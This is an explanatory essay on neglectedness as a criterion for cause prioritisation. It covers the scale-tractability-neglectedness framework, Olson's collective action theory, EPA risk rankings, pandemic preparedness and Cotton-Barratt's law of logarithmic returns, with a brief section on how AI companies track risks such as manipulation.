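# Does the smallest concerned group deserve priority? Neglectedness as a guide to which risks to work on

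## The argument and the terms it uses

Neglectedness measures how few people and how little money currently go to a problem. Foundations, charity evaluators and career advisers use it to help decide which problems to work on, usually together with two other measures, how much good it would do to solve the problem (its scale) and how much progress extra effort would make (its tractability). The reasoning behind it is what economists call diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so those who come late to a well-funded problem find mostly worse ones left, and each added dollar achieves less than the one before.

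A bolder argument applies the idea to groups of people. Several groups may each worry about a different risk: a pandemic, say, or a volcanic eruption that ruins harvests worldwide, or a solar storm that knocks out power grids. A donor who can help only one of them has to choose. According to the argument, the smallest group should come first, because its concern is the one that everybody else is likeliest to pass over. It has four steps:

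1. Few people share the concern.
2. So others are likely to ignore the risk.
3. So good opportunities to reduce the risk are still there, and nobody has taken them.
4. So the next unit of effort, whether a year of someone's work or a dollar, should go there.

Suppose 50,000 people worry about the pandemic, 2,000 about the eruption and 30 about the solar storm (the numbers are invented). The donor should then help the 30 people who worry about the solar storm.

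Only the claim about untaken opportunities directly supports this conclusion. The headcount and the inattention matter as evidence for that claim. A donor who learned from grid engineers that a cheap and useful study had no funder could skip the headcount.

Each "so" also adds an assumption. The step from a small group to an ignored risk assumes that attention and money depend on how many people are concerned, but the thirty might include a billionaire or the head of a national grid. The step from an ignored risk to untaken opportunities assumes that others passed it over for some reason other than its being hopeless or trivial. And the opportunities on solar storms should get the next dollar only if they are better than the ones still open on pandemics and eruptions, which depends on scale and tractability as much as on neglect.

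### Where the framework came from

The method of ranking problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness, often shortened to ITN (with "importance" for scale), started at GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. In 2012 GiveWell observed that most big foundations pick their causes "from the heart" and ask hard questions only afterwards, and it set out to ask some of them before choosing. Two of the criteria on its first list concerned neglect. One was a shortage of other strong funders, and the other was a shortage of "constituents", people who could get the change they need by paying for it or by pressing a government for it.

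A year later, GiveWell's co-founder Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, described the target as causes where philanthropic money and presence are "unusually low relative to the importance, tractability, and opportunities". GiveWell Labs, which did this work, later became Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

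The method soon reached career advice. In *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013), 80,000 Hours told readers to look for causes that are important, tractable and uncrowded, and credited the names of these criteria to GiveWell Labs. The framework was a checklist, with questions such as whether well-defined interventions exist and whether anyone has trial data on them. Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, pointed out that the criteria overlap. A problem can stay tractable because few people have worked on it, and that fact then counts in its favor twice.

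The numerical version came out of work with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines each factor in units, so that multiplying the three gives the good done by one more person or dollar. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the largest change was to tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability. It went from a qualitative score to the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve, perhaps 10 to 100% where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow.

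### Basic terms

The fourth step is about *marginal* impact, the good that one more dollar or person does. *Average* impact is the total good divided by the total number of dollars. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* describes an imaginary foundation that cures rare diseases in cute puppies. The foundation can already pay for its medical research, so a new donation goes to another professional puppy cuddler, even though the average dollar buys a good deal of medicine.

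Risks may never come to pass, so comparing them requires taking probability into account. This is usually done with *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Cutting the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people from 2% to 1% saves 10,000 lives in expectation, though it will actually save either a million or none. 80,000 Hours scores projects this way, and treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to reducing the problem by a tenth with certainty. It concedes that people who dislike gambles may not find the two equally good.

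An *existential risk* is a risk of the end of civilisation, for example through a nuclear war or a pandemic that nobody recovered from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, and he has argued that we should judge how actions affect humanity's long-run welfare mainly by their effect on this risk. Much of the writing on neglectedness comes from people persuaded by that argument, which is one reason it discusses obscure catastrophes so often.

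*Scale* is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. On the 2013 figures that 80,000 Hours uses, cancer accounts for about 8% of the world's ill health and malaria for 2.7%, so cancer is about three times as large a problem. *Tractability* is the share of the problem that doubling the resources would be expected to solve. It is zero for the perpetual motion machine, even though free energy would be valuable. Ageing is less clear-cut. It lies behind almost two thirds of global ill health, and only a handful of institutes study how to prevent its causes, but many scientists think the problem is very hard, which is part of the reason there are so few institutes.

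*Neglectedness* is how few resources a problem now gets, and *crowdedness* is its opposite. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, which makes factory farming at least 3,000 times more neglected.

### Three meanings of "neglected"

The word "neglectedness" is confusing because people who write about priorities use it to mean at least three things. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists three: few resources go to the problem, fewer resources go to it than should, or other funders value the results less than you do.

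In the plain sense of the word, a problem is neglected if it gets few resources, for whatever reason. 80,000 Hours' numerical framework and the EA Forum's wiki entry, *Neglectedness*, both use this meaning. It is the best one for the word when used without qualification, because it leaves open whether the problem deserves more resources. Cotton-Barratt (2016), a researcher at Oxford who compared doing good to mining for gold, used "uncrowdedness" instead because some people take "neglected" to mean that an area ought to get more.

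That further claim is that a problem is *under-resourced*, meaning that it gets fewer resources than its size and tractability warrant, whatever the total. Karnofsky used his 2013 phrase in this sense, and Open Philanthropy later applied the same idea when it asked whether important parts of a possible cause get "little support relative to their importance".

A problem is *undervalued* from a person's point of view when others care less about solving it than that person does. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) quantifies this. Suppose society spreads its money until a dollar buys equally good things everywhere, judged by society's own values. If a dollar then buys either a basket of ordinary goods or ten units of relief from animal suffering, society is indifferent between the two. Someone who cares ten times as much about animal suffering values one unit of relief as much as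 the whole basket, so for that person a dollar spent on animals does ten times as much good as a dollar spent on the basket. In general, caring K times as much about something makes work on it K times as effective, all else equal. Strictly, the comparison is with the marginal backer, the person who cares least about the cause and still finds it worth paying for.

A problem can be neglected in one of these ways and not in another. Nobody funds perpetual motion, so it is as neglected as a project can be, but it is not under-resourced, because money would not help. The same is true of Cotton-Barratt's example of a lone bee in difficulty, which nobody else is helping but which is not worth an hour of his time. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* puts the world's spending on climate change in 2020 at about $600 billion, so climate change is not neglected,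 but it could still be under-resourced if the damage warrants more. Factory farming is neglected by anyone's count, but only people who give animals more weight than others do consider it undervalued.

Whether tuberculosis counts as neglected depends on what it is compared with. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* compares the $800 million a year spent on tuberculosis research with more than $80 billion for cancer. Cancer kills about eight times as many people but gets about a hundred times the money, or roughly twelve times as much per death. By that measure, tuberculosis looks badly under-resourced. But specialists in tropical medicine would be surprised to hear it called neglected. The phrase "neglected tropical diseases" dates from the early 2000s, and Vanderslott's *Neglect in policy problems* explains that it distinguished lesser-known illnesses from a well-funded "big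 three" of HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis.

"Neglected" can also mean, more loosely, that extra resources would do a lot of good. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, includes this among his definitions and says that it is the one that ultimately matters. Low spending and low regard are easier to measure, but they matter only as proxies for it. But if "neglected" already means "a good place for the next dollar", then calling the smallest group's concern neglected assumes the conclusion of the four-step argument.

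### Who is concerned and who would be harmed

The argument depends on the size of the *concerned group*, the people who worry about a risk and work or speak on it. This group is different from the people the risk would harm, who are often far more numerous. Lead poisoning kills more than 1.5 million people a year, yet before 2024 it drew only $10 to 15 million a year from philanthropists, according to Coefficient Giving. The gap is widest for an existential risk, which would harm everyone. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, recalls that 80,000 Hours recommended work on pandemics long before COVID-19 and on AI risk long before ChatGPT, when few people gave either much thought. The concerned group can also be the larger one, as when a rare disease has a few hundred patients and tens of thousands of donors.

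The "smallest group" is the group of people concerned about a problem, not the group it harms. A problem that harms few people is small in scale, which counts against giving it priority, but a problem that few people are concerned about may still be large. The two groups are connected, because victims who have money and votes tend to become advocates. GiveWell had this in mind when it referred to "constituents", and it noted that philanthropy commonly works for the people with the least money and power. Farm animals and people not yet born are the extreme case, because they cannot join the concerned group at all.

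### What "priority" can mean

"The smallest group should come first" could be a demand for any of four things, which differ enormously in how much they require. The least demanding is a hearing, in which someone listens to the thirty people worried about solar storms and weighs their reasons. John Stuart Mill asked for about as much for minority opinions.

An investigation takes more work, but not much more. Karnofsky planned on about 20 hours for a shallow look at a cause, to learn what the problem is, what anyone could do about it and who else is working on it, and about three months for a deeper one. Coefficient Giving has investigated hundreds of causes since 2012, including geomagnetic storms. If a cause still looks good after a literature review and perhaps a few exploratory grants, the organisation hires someone to run a fund and commits to it for several years.

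The fourth step is about the next dollar. In a small field, new funding can exceed all earlier spending. For example, Coefficient Giving's fund for lead exposure, launched in 2024, paid out $42 million in its first year and more than tripled philanthropic spending on the problem.

A claim on the next dollar does not entitle the smallest group's risk to most of the budget. Cotton-Barratt explains why with two gold deposits, one small and near the surface, the other large and deep. The first miner should go to the small deposit and will soon extract most of its gold, so the next ten should go to the large one. He calls where to send the next miner a question of *marginal* priority, and how many miners each site should get in total a question of *absolute* priority. In his view, climate change may rank near the top on absolute priority but well down the list on marginal priority, because so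 much effort already goes into it. He makes an exception for anyone with a much better way of making progress on it than the usual ones.

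## Why concerns with few backers are passed over, and when they are not

The first step of the argument is that other people will probably ignore a risk that few worry about. One reason to expect this is that elected governments respond to votes. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a majority can reject a project whose benefits exceed its costs if everyone pays but only a minority benefits. Suppose a town of 1,000 people could build a flood wall for $3,000, and the wall is worth $50 to each of the 100 people who live by the river. The wall would bring $5,000 of benefits, but if the town charged every resident $3, the 900 people who live uphill would lose money and would vote it down.

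Voters can also reject protection against a risk that threatens everyone, because they vote on what they believe. If all 1,000 residents live on the flood plain but only 100 think the river will ever flood, the flood wall still loses by 900 votes to 100. Similarly, charities that depend on small gifts raise less for risks that worry few people. If everyone who worries about a risk gives $20, the 50,000 people worried about a pandemic raise $1 million, and the 30 worried about a solar storm raise $600.

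Many of those who would benefit from preventing a disaster have no say in whether it is prevented. Farm animals and future people cannot vote or donate, and foreigners vote in other countries. Olson noted that governments tend to ignore benefits that fall outside their borders. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if it paid to prevent a worldwide famine after a volcanic eruption, most of the people it protected would be foreigners. Future generations are in much the same position, except that they have no government to share the cost.

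Prevention is also at a disadvantage because nobody sees it work. A politician who sends food after a failed harvest can point to the people who ate it, but one who paid for grain stores has only an expense to show if no eruption occurs that decade.

Attention to a risk also tends to attract more attention. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe two motives that can spread belief in a danger. People who know little about a chemical in the water take their neighbors' alarm as evidence and repeat it, which gives the next person more evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to look callous. Presumably both motives also work in reverse. When almost nobody talks about solar storms, people take the silence as evidence that there is nothing to worry about, and anyone who brings them up looks odd.

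But a cascade can start with very few people. A concern with thirty backers may have millions a year later if one of them is good at speaking on television. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", and they think such campaigns sometimes do good and sometimes do harm.

### The small groups that get their way

In most of his book, Olson argued the opposite, that small groups organise more easily than large ones and often gain by making the large ones worse off.

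Olson starts from the observation that many goods reach everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to get them. Suppose a tariff on imported bolts would earn domestic bolt makers $10 million, and lobbying for it costs $500,000. If two identical firms make all the bolts, each would gain $5 million, so either would be willing to pay for the whole campaign. Olson calls this a *privileged* group. With forty firms, each gains $250,000 and none would pay alone, but there are few enough of them to notice who isn't contributing and agree to share the cost. This is an *intermediate* group, which may or may not succeed. Now suppose the $10 million comes from a million customers. Each loses $10, which is too little to justify writing to a congressman, and nobody would notice whether any one customer wrote. Olson calls this a *latent* group.

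The condition for a privileged group is short enough to write down. If the good is worth V to the whole group and costs C, a member whose share of the benefit is F will pay for it alone whenever

F × V > C.

If all members are identical, F is 1 divided by the number of members, so it shrinks as the group grows. Organising everyone also becomes harder.

Olson had a good deal of evidence that business lobbies fit this pattern. An index of American lobbying in the late 1940s listed 1,247 organisations, excluding Indian tribes, and 825 of them represented business. Most of the trade associations were small. Of 421 in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Individual industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, while the business community as a whole, a latent group, failed to stop progressive taxation. Large groups that did organise usually offered their members something besides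 lobbying. American doctors joined their medical association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and the association's political power was a by-product.

Olson's theory is about the number of people who would *benefit*, which can differ from the number who worry. In a trade association like the bolt makers', the firms that worry about the tariff are the same firms that gain from it. Among groups like that, a donor who put the smallest first would be giving money to people who already get more than their share. But the people who worry about a shared risk are usually a tiny fraction of those who would gain from reducing it.

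Suppose that protecting the American power grid against solar storms is worth $30 billion, spread evenly over 300 million people. The thirty people who campaign for it would gain $100 each, or $3,000 in total, whereas thirty firms sharing a $30 billion subsidy would gain $1 billion each. In Olson's terms, the campaigners belong to a latent group of 300 million people, almost all of whom leave the work to others. Each campaigner has the same small incentive as the rest of the public, even though the campaigners are as few as the firms in a trade association.

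A small group worried about a risk may be worse off than consumers. In a 1971 appendix, Olson accepted a critic's point that politicians sometimes look after unorganised people to win their votes. Consumers can therefore get a law passed without a lobby if there are enough of them and they care. Thirty people worried about solar storms have too few votes for this, and they have no private stake in the issue either.

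This theory doesn't easily explain why the thirty campaign at all. Olson admitted that he had little to say about lobbies that speak up for other people. He could have assumed that their members act to gain a feeling of moral worth, but then any behavior would count as self-interested, and no evidence could refute the theory. In a footnote he suggested that people who expect a utopia may think its benefits are infinite, so that even a minute share is worth a sacrifice. He had political and religious movements in mind, but the reasoning also fits someone who believes that an existential risk threatens an enormous future and who cares about that future as other people care about their own income. For such a person, F × V can exceed C even when F is minuscule. Some people are like that, but not many, which would help to explain why these groups exist and why they are small.

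Some concerned groups are more like the bolt makers. Patients' groups for rare diseases are one example, since each family has a great deal to gain. Another is a group with one very large member. Olson observed that when stakes are unequal, the member with the most to gain often pays and the rest benefit without paying, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. A power company with billions of dollars in transformers might fund research on solar storms to protect itself, however many other people were worried. A foundation with unusual values can play the same role, as Coefficient Giving did for lead exposure.

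### What Americans feared and what the experts ranked

Olson's theory makes it likely that shared risks that worry few people are underfunded, but it doesn't show this. American environmental policy in the 1980s provides a fairly close test, because officials ranked a long list of risks and pollsters asked the public about many of the same ones.

In 1986 and 1987, about 75 senior managers and experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared 31 environmental problems for a report called *Unfinished Business*. They judged each problem separately for cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and damage to welfare, such as harm to materials. They counted only the risk that remained with existing controls in place, and they didn't try to add the four kinds of risk together. Frederick Allen, who sat on the report's task force, compared the results in EPA Journal (1987) with Roper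 Organization polls from 1984 to 1986. The report and the polls used slightly different categories, so the comparison is rough.

| Problem | EPA task force | Public (rank out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | High (1st) |
| Chemical accidents | Medium to low | High (3rd) |
| Outdoor air pollution | High to medium | High (4th) |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Medium (6th) |
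| Pesticides on food | High to medium | Medium (7th) |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low (10th) |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low (11th) |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low (15th) |

The number of people exposed to a risk didn't determine how many worried about it. Almost everyone breathes indoor air and uses consumer products. Relatively few people live near a hazardous waste site, and the public knew this. In the polls, only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health, but 76% called chemical waste disposal one of the most serious environmental problems.

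Allen's explanation was that people overestimate dramatic and dreaded dangers and underestimate familiar ones that kill people one at a time. Waste dumps are intrusive, nobody nearby volunteered for them, and there is usually a company to blame. Indoor air pollution has many small sources, most of them things people like having in the house. Global warming had no single culprit either, and in 1987 most people had barely heard of it.

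In *Reducing Risk* (1990), the EPA's Science Advisory Board reviewed the exercise and agreed that there was little correlation between the resources a problem received and the risk it posed. Congress and the agency gave the most money and attention to the problems the public feared most. Hammitt, in *Comparative Risk Analysis*, draws the same conclusion from the agency's budget and staffing.

This is fairly good evidence for the first step of the argument. Few people worried about indoor air pollution, and it got little money, even though 75 government specialists considered it one of the larger health risks. Public worry affected spending largely through legislation. The public complained to Congress, Congress passed a law on the problem, and the EPA spent what the law required. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, noted that the agency worked under about a dozen such statutes, which left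 it little freedom to move money toward larger risks. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, also lists bureaucratic habits and poor data as obstacles. A budget can therefore reflect how many people were worried when the law passed, even years after the worry has faded.

Allen didn't think the table simply showed that the experts were right and the public was wrong, because the experts had deliberately left out things people care about, such as whether a risk is voluntary. Vermont's ranking is helpful here because ordinary citizens did it.

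In *A focus on risk*, Minard describes the Vermont project, which he directed from 1989. Three groups of state employees gathered evidence on health, ecosystems and quality of life respectively, and a committee of 20 members of the public made the final ranking. Over a year, the committee held forums around the state, asked Vermonters which problems worried them and why, took lessons from outside experts, and attended a full weekend of briefings. It also took feelings into account, and its criteria for quality of life included fairness, peace of mind and a sense of community.

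An informal survey had found that Vermonters worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. After a year of study, the committee ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the state's highest risks and drinking water in the middle. The state's budget was much closer to the survey's priorities than to the committee's. So at least part of the gap between experts and the public seems to come from how long each has studied the question.

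None of this proves that the budgets were wrong. Both projects measured the risk left over after existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the government was spending a lot on it. Minard gives the example of sewage, which poses little risk to American rivers because treatment plants clean it first. That low risk is no reason to close the plants. Hazardous waste may also have ranked low partly because of the money spent on it.

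People who study risk can also pass one over. In 1996 Hammitt asked 56 people at a conference on comparing risks to sort 24 risks into high, medium and low priority. Of these, 93% put asteroid and comet impacts in the low group, the same share as for electromagnetic fields. Scientists had found little evidence that electromagnetic fields cause harm, but Hammitt was less sure that asteroids belonged in the low group. On the estimate he cites, an object at least two kilometers across hits the Earth about once in a million years, and everyone would feel the effects. Over a 70-year life that is a chance of about 70 in a million, while regulators often start to worry about a chemical when the risk is one in a million. He thought the low ranking matched the limited attention the risk had received, and that the lack of attention might be a mistake.

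### A risk with plenty of backers

Governments neglected pandemic preparedness even though it had many prominent backers and about as much official support as a cause can get. This suggests that a small following is not the main reason risks are neglected.

In 2019, a few months before COVID-19, a report from a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world's economy, which was then more than $4 trillion. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, or at most about $15 billion a year worldwide if that held everywhere. At that price, even without counting deaths, the spending would have paid for itself if it prevented one such pandemic every 270 years or so.

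At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations on pandemic preparedness since the 2009 swine flu outbreak, but governments never carried out most of their recommendations. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. In 2024, one independent panel complained that governments find it more attractive to spend heavily during a crisis than to prevent one. The most likely reason is that voters reward governments for relief but not for preparation, and another commission would not change that.

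The prediction depends heavily on how one counts the concerned group. The group concerned about pandemics can be counted as small, since eleven commissions are a few hundred people and most voters in 2019 never thought about pandemics. Polls can give a much larger count, because many people say they are worried about a risk when asked but never think of it otherwise. This is well documented for AI. Plenty of Americans express concern about it, but when Gallup asks them to name the country's most important problem, only about half a percent name AI or computer technology. The number who put a risk near the top of their list is probably the better count for predicting votes and budgets, and for most catastrophes that number is tiny.

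A large profession can also overlook the worst case in its own field. Computer security employs many people, who keep losses from everyday attacks tolerable, but the field has no tradition of modelling a failure that takes down most of the internet at once. Counting security engineers would therefore make that risk look better covered than it is. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has warned that losses from cyberattacks could be far larger than insurers can absorb.

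### What predicts neglect better than a headcount

The attention a risk gets depends more on how it feels than on how many people it threatens. For *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) ran two experiments. In the first, they vividly described the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water and asked people what they would pay to eliminate it. The answers didn't change when the risk was ten times larger. In the second, people asked for about the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as a 100% chance. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments behave in much the same way because they respond to public pressure, and give shark attacks and terrorism as examples.

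If people hardly respond to the size of a frightening risk, a dull risk can be ten times larger and still get less money. Fear also helps determine how many people worry about a risk, so the more frightening risks often have more people concerned about them. A vivid new danger might be an exception because few people have heard of it yet, but it would be risky to assume that the small group worried about it will stay ignored for long.

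A risk may also be passed over because it doesn't fit the rules of the institution that would have to deal with it. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk, writes about "orphan risks", which matter but have no organisation set up to manage them. In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), he compares the safety documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote for themselves with the ones they wrote to comply with the law. He finds that in their own documents, the companies favor risks that pass four filters: the company can measure the risk, the harm would be severe, someone can audit the work, and dealing with the risk wouldn't put the company at much of a disadvantage against its competitors.

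His main example is persuasion, the danger that people will use AI models to change what others believe. In December 2023 OpenAI made it one of four tracked risks, with its own scale from low to critical. The company dropped it in April 2025, saying its framework was for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI still dealt with persuasion through its usage policies, but without published thresholds. In May 2026 it brought back much the same risk under the name "harmful manipulation", in a document written to meet new requirements in California and the European Union.

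OpenAI dropped manipulation in 2025 because the risk failed a test of severity, and took it up again when the law required it. Nobody at the company said that fewer people were worried about it, and Maynard sees little sign that the danger suddenly grew in between. One risk at one company is weak evidence, but the pattern resembles the EPA's, where statutes decided what got money and the agency's experts could do little about it.

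Headcount best predicts neglect when the benefits of reducing a risk are spread over many people, the money has to come from voters or small donors, and no single backer gains enough to pay alone. The thirty people worried about solar storms may well be in that position, but a donor would learn more from asking who would lose the most money in a storm and whether anyone is legally responsible for preventing the damage. If a regulator already requires power companies to protect their transformers, there may be only thirty because other people are doing the work. But the risk could stay neglected even with 50,000 people worried about it if nobody has that duty and the companies expect the government to cover their losses.

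## Why the first people to work on a problem may achieve the most

Even if everyone else ignores solar storms, the next dollar should go there only if early work on the problem is unusually productive. People usually expect it to be because of diminishing returns. Suppose the thirty people who worry about solar storms can choose among three projects (the numbers are invented). A survey of which transformers would fail costs $100,000 and prevents $10 million of expected damage, or $100 per dollar spent. A stock of spare transformers costs $10 million and prevents $100 million, or $10 per dollar. Rebuilding the most exposed parts of the grid costs $1 billion and prevents $2 billion, or $2 per dollar. All three are worth doing, but whoever comes first will presumably do the survey. Once others have paid for the survey and the spares, a newcomer can only help to rebuild the grid.

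The first donor does 50 times as much per dollar as the last, even if both are equally clever and generous. This difference arises only if early donors can tell good projects from bad ones. If they chose projects at random and finished each before choosing the next, the last project would be as good, on average, as the first. So how fast returns diminish depends on both the opportunities and how people choose among them.

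### The law of logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, worked out what to expect in a field made up of many separate problems, such as a branch of science or a campaign for a range of new laws. His "law of logarithmic returns" is that the total benefit from such a field tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources put into it, over a reasonable range. If R is everything invested in the field so far, the total benefit B is roughly

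B = k × ln R + c,

where k is larger for richer fields and c is a constant. One more dollar then adds about k/R. Doubling the resources adds about 0.69 × k, whether the field goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The benefit of the doubling is the same, but it costs a thousand times as much in the larger field, so each dollar does a thousandth as much.

The derivation starts from a list of problems, each with a difficulty (the work needed to solve it) and a benefit. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. For example, there might be ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost about $10 million and ten that cost about $100 million. He also assumes that benefit is unrelated to difficulty, so solving a $100 million problem is worth no more, on average, than solving a $1 million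 one.

Now people solve the problems, starting with the easiest. The first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion. Each batch costs ten times as much as the one before but does about as much good, because each has ten problems and the harder ones are no more valuable. If the difficulties are spread smoothly, the same reasoning works for batches that each cost twice as much as the one before.

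The result depends on its assumptions. If harder problems were more valuable in proportion to their difficulty, a dollar would do as much good at the end as at the beginning. If the easiest breakthroughs were also the most valuable, as sometimes happens, returns would fall faster than the law implies. The result also assumes that the problems differ from one another. Giving a bed net to each of a million families is one task repeated a million times, and the last net costs about as much as the first.

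People may also not know which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt therefore compares three orders of work:

- People who know both the benefits and the difficulties start with the problem that has the best ratio of benefit to difficulty. The ratios also spread over several orders of magnitude, provided that benefits vary less than difficulties do, so the argument about batches works for ratios too.
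- People who know only the difficulties start with the easiest problem.
- People who know nothing work on all the problems in parallel, with equal effort on each.

Returns diminish even for people who know nothing, because when everyone works on everything, the easy problems still get solved first. Real researchers know something but not everything, so Cotton-Barratt expects their results to lie between this case and the case of perfect knowledge.

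He tested the parallel case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes one unit of work and each one after it takes 5% more than the last, so the hardest takes about 125. He compared the value of extra work after 200 units and after 1,000. Since 1,000 is five times 200, logarithmic returns would cut the value of one more unit to a fifth. In the parallel case it fell only to about a quarter. The table also gives the figures for solving the same problems easiest first, which is the same as taking the best ratio of benefit to work first when all the benefits are equal.

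| Order of work | Solved after 200 units | Solved after 1,000 units | Cost of the next solution after 200 units | Cost of the next solution after 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest first | 49 | 80 | about 11 | about 50 |
| All in parallel | 16 | 58 | about 9 | about 34 |

Working in parallel is much less efficient, but its returns fall more slowly, because each solved problem frees effort for the rest. The gap widens as the problems run out. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the value of extra work if returns were logarithmic, but in the parallel case that value fell only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems instead of 100, it nearly halved, falling by a factor of 1.9.

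Cotton-Barratt suspects that this slower decline is mostly an artefact of the model. In most fields, answering questions raises new ones, so researchers don't end up all working on the last few. He thinks the classification of finite simple groups, a huge but bounded project in mathematics, may have been an exception.

### Very young fields, finished fields and single discoveries

The formula can't be right at the start of a field. As R approaches zero, k/R grows without limit, so the first dollar would do an infinite amount of good. But even the best opportunity costs something, and there are usually a few others nearly as good.

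When people solve the 100 problems easiest first, the next solution takes roughly 1 + 0.05 × R units of work, where R is the work already done. Going from 2 units to 10 is a fivefold increase, just like going from 200 to 1,000, but it raises the work needed for the next solution only from 1.1 units to 1.5. Someone who arrives after 10 units of work can therefore do almost three quarters as much as someone who arrives after 2, whereas the logarithmic formula gives a fifth.

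In a companion essay on real data, Cotton-Barratt says that returns may be better than logarithmic early in a field and worse late in it. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the number of all contributors and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in young ones. Under a square-root law, a field with ten times the resources has about a third of the marginal impact, rather than the tenth that a logarithmic law would give. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure that counting first-rate contributors is a good way to measure progress, and neither measure is about charity.

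Still, both the arithmetic and the data are reasons for caution about very small groups. If 30 people work on one risk and 300 on an otherwise identical one, then by the logarithmic formula, the next person would be ten times as useful in the smaller field. The true advantage is probably smaller, and it could be negative if a field needs a minimum size to get anything done.

People who join a field late may find no problems left to solve. Once smallpox had been eradicated, another vaccination campaign against it would have saved nobody, however much the earlier ones had achieved.

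The law also fails when one discovery is worth far more than all the others, because nearly all of the field's total benefit then comes at once, when somebody makes that discovery. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating such a field as a single problem, for which he has a separate argument.

### A single problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how much work it will take to build an economical fusion reactor, even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt models a problem like this as one where spending achieves nothing until it reaches a threshold, D, at which point the whole problem is solved. The model has no easy early gains, yet he still gets logarithmic returns, because people don't know what D is.

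His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range of costs has more than about a 30% chance of containing D. If x is the lowest plausible cost and y the highest, the simplest assumption is that every tenfold range between them is equally likely. The chance that a total of z dollars will be enough is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose a new device to protect power grids from solar storms might cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion to develop, with a 25% chance that the true cost falls in each of the four tenfold ranges in between. Every doubling of the budget then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $10 million to $20 million takes an extra $10 million, while going from $1 billion to $2 billion takes an extra $1 billion. Judged before anyone starts work, the smaller doubling therefore adds a hundred times as much chance of success per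 dollar.

But a donor who arrives late also knows that the earlier spending failed, which rules out the cheaper solutions and makes it likelier that the answer is in the range that is left. If $10 million has failed, three tenfold ranges of possible cost remain, and the next doubling of spending has a 10% chance of success. If $1 billion has failed, only one range remains, and the next doubling has a 30% chance. The chance of success per million dollars is therefore 1% for the early donor and 0.03% for the late one, so the early donor's advantage is about 33-fold instead of 100-fold.

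This correction depends on having an upper limit. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and represents the beliefs of someone with no idea of the problem's scale. Then the chance of success from the next dollar is proportional to 1/z, and the early donor keeps the full hundredfold advantage. He admits that neither version should be taken too literally, since people working on a problem usually learn more about it than that it remains unsolved. For example, physicists can see that an extra $100 today won't complete a fusion reactor.

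When a field contains many problems, its history can show progress slowing as spending grows. The history of a single problem would show no progress until the solution arrived, so the logarithmic curve describes only what a poorly informed person should expect beforehand. If the grid device will cost $500 million, the first million achieves nothing unless other people eventually spend the remaining $499 million.

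Better information can also remove the advantage of going first. If engineers know that the device needs at least $100 million of routine testing, the first million has no chance of finishing the job. If they know that a slow method would work for $5 billion, the chance of success rises sharply when total spending reaches that amount, and the money that brings the total there is worth more than the formula implies. The device might also be impossible, so a donor who thinks there is a 20% chance that it can be built at all should multiply all the earlier chances by 0.2.

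### Do returns diminish like this in practice?

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred the logarithmic law from the history of science. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), he observed that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. The law would explain this pattern. If resources double every 15 years, say, and each doubling yields the same number of discoveries, then discoveries come at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt derived the law before he came across Rescher's work, which makes their agreement a little more impressive.

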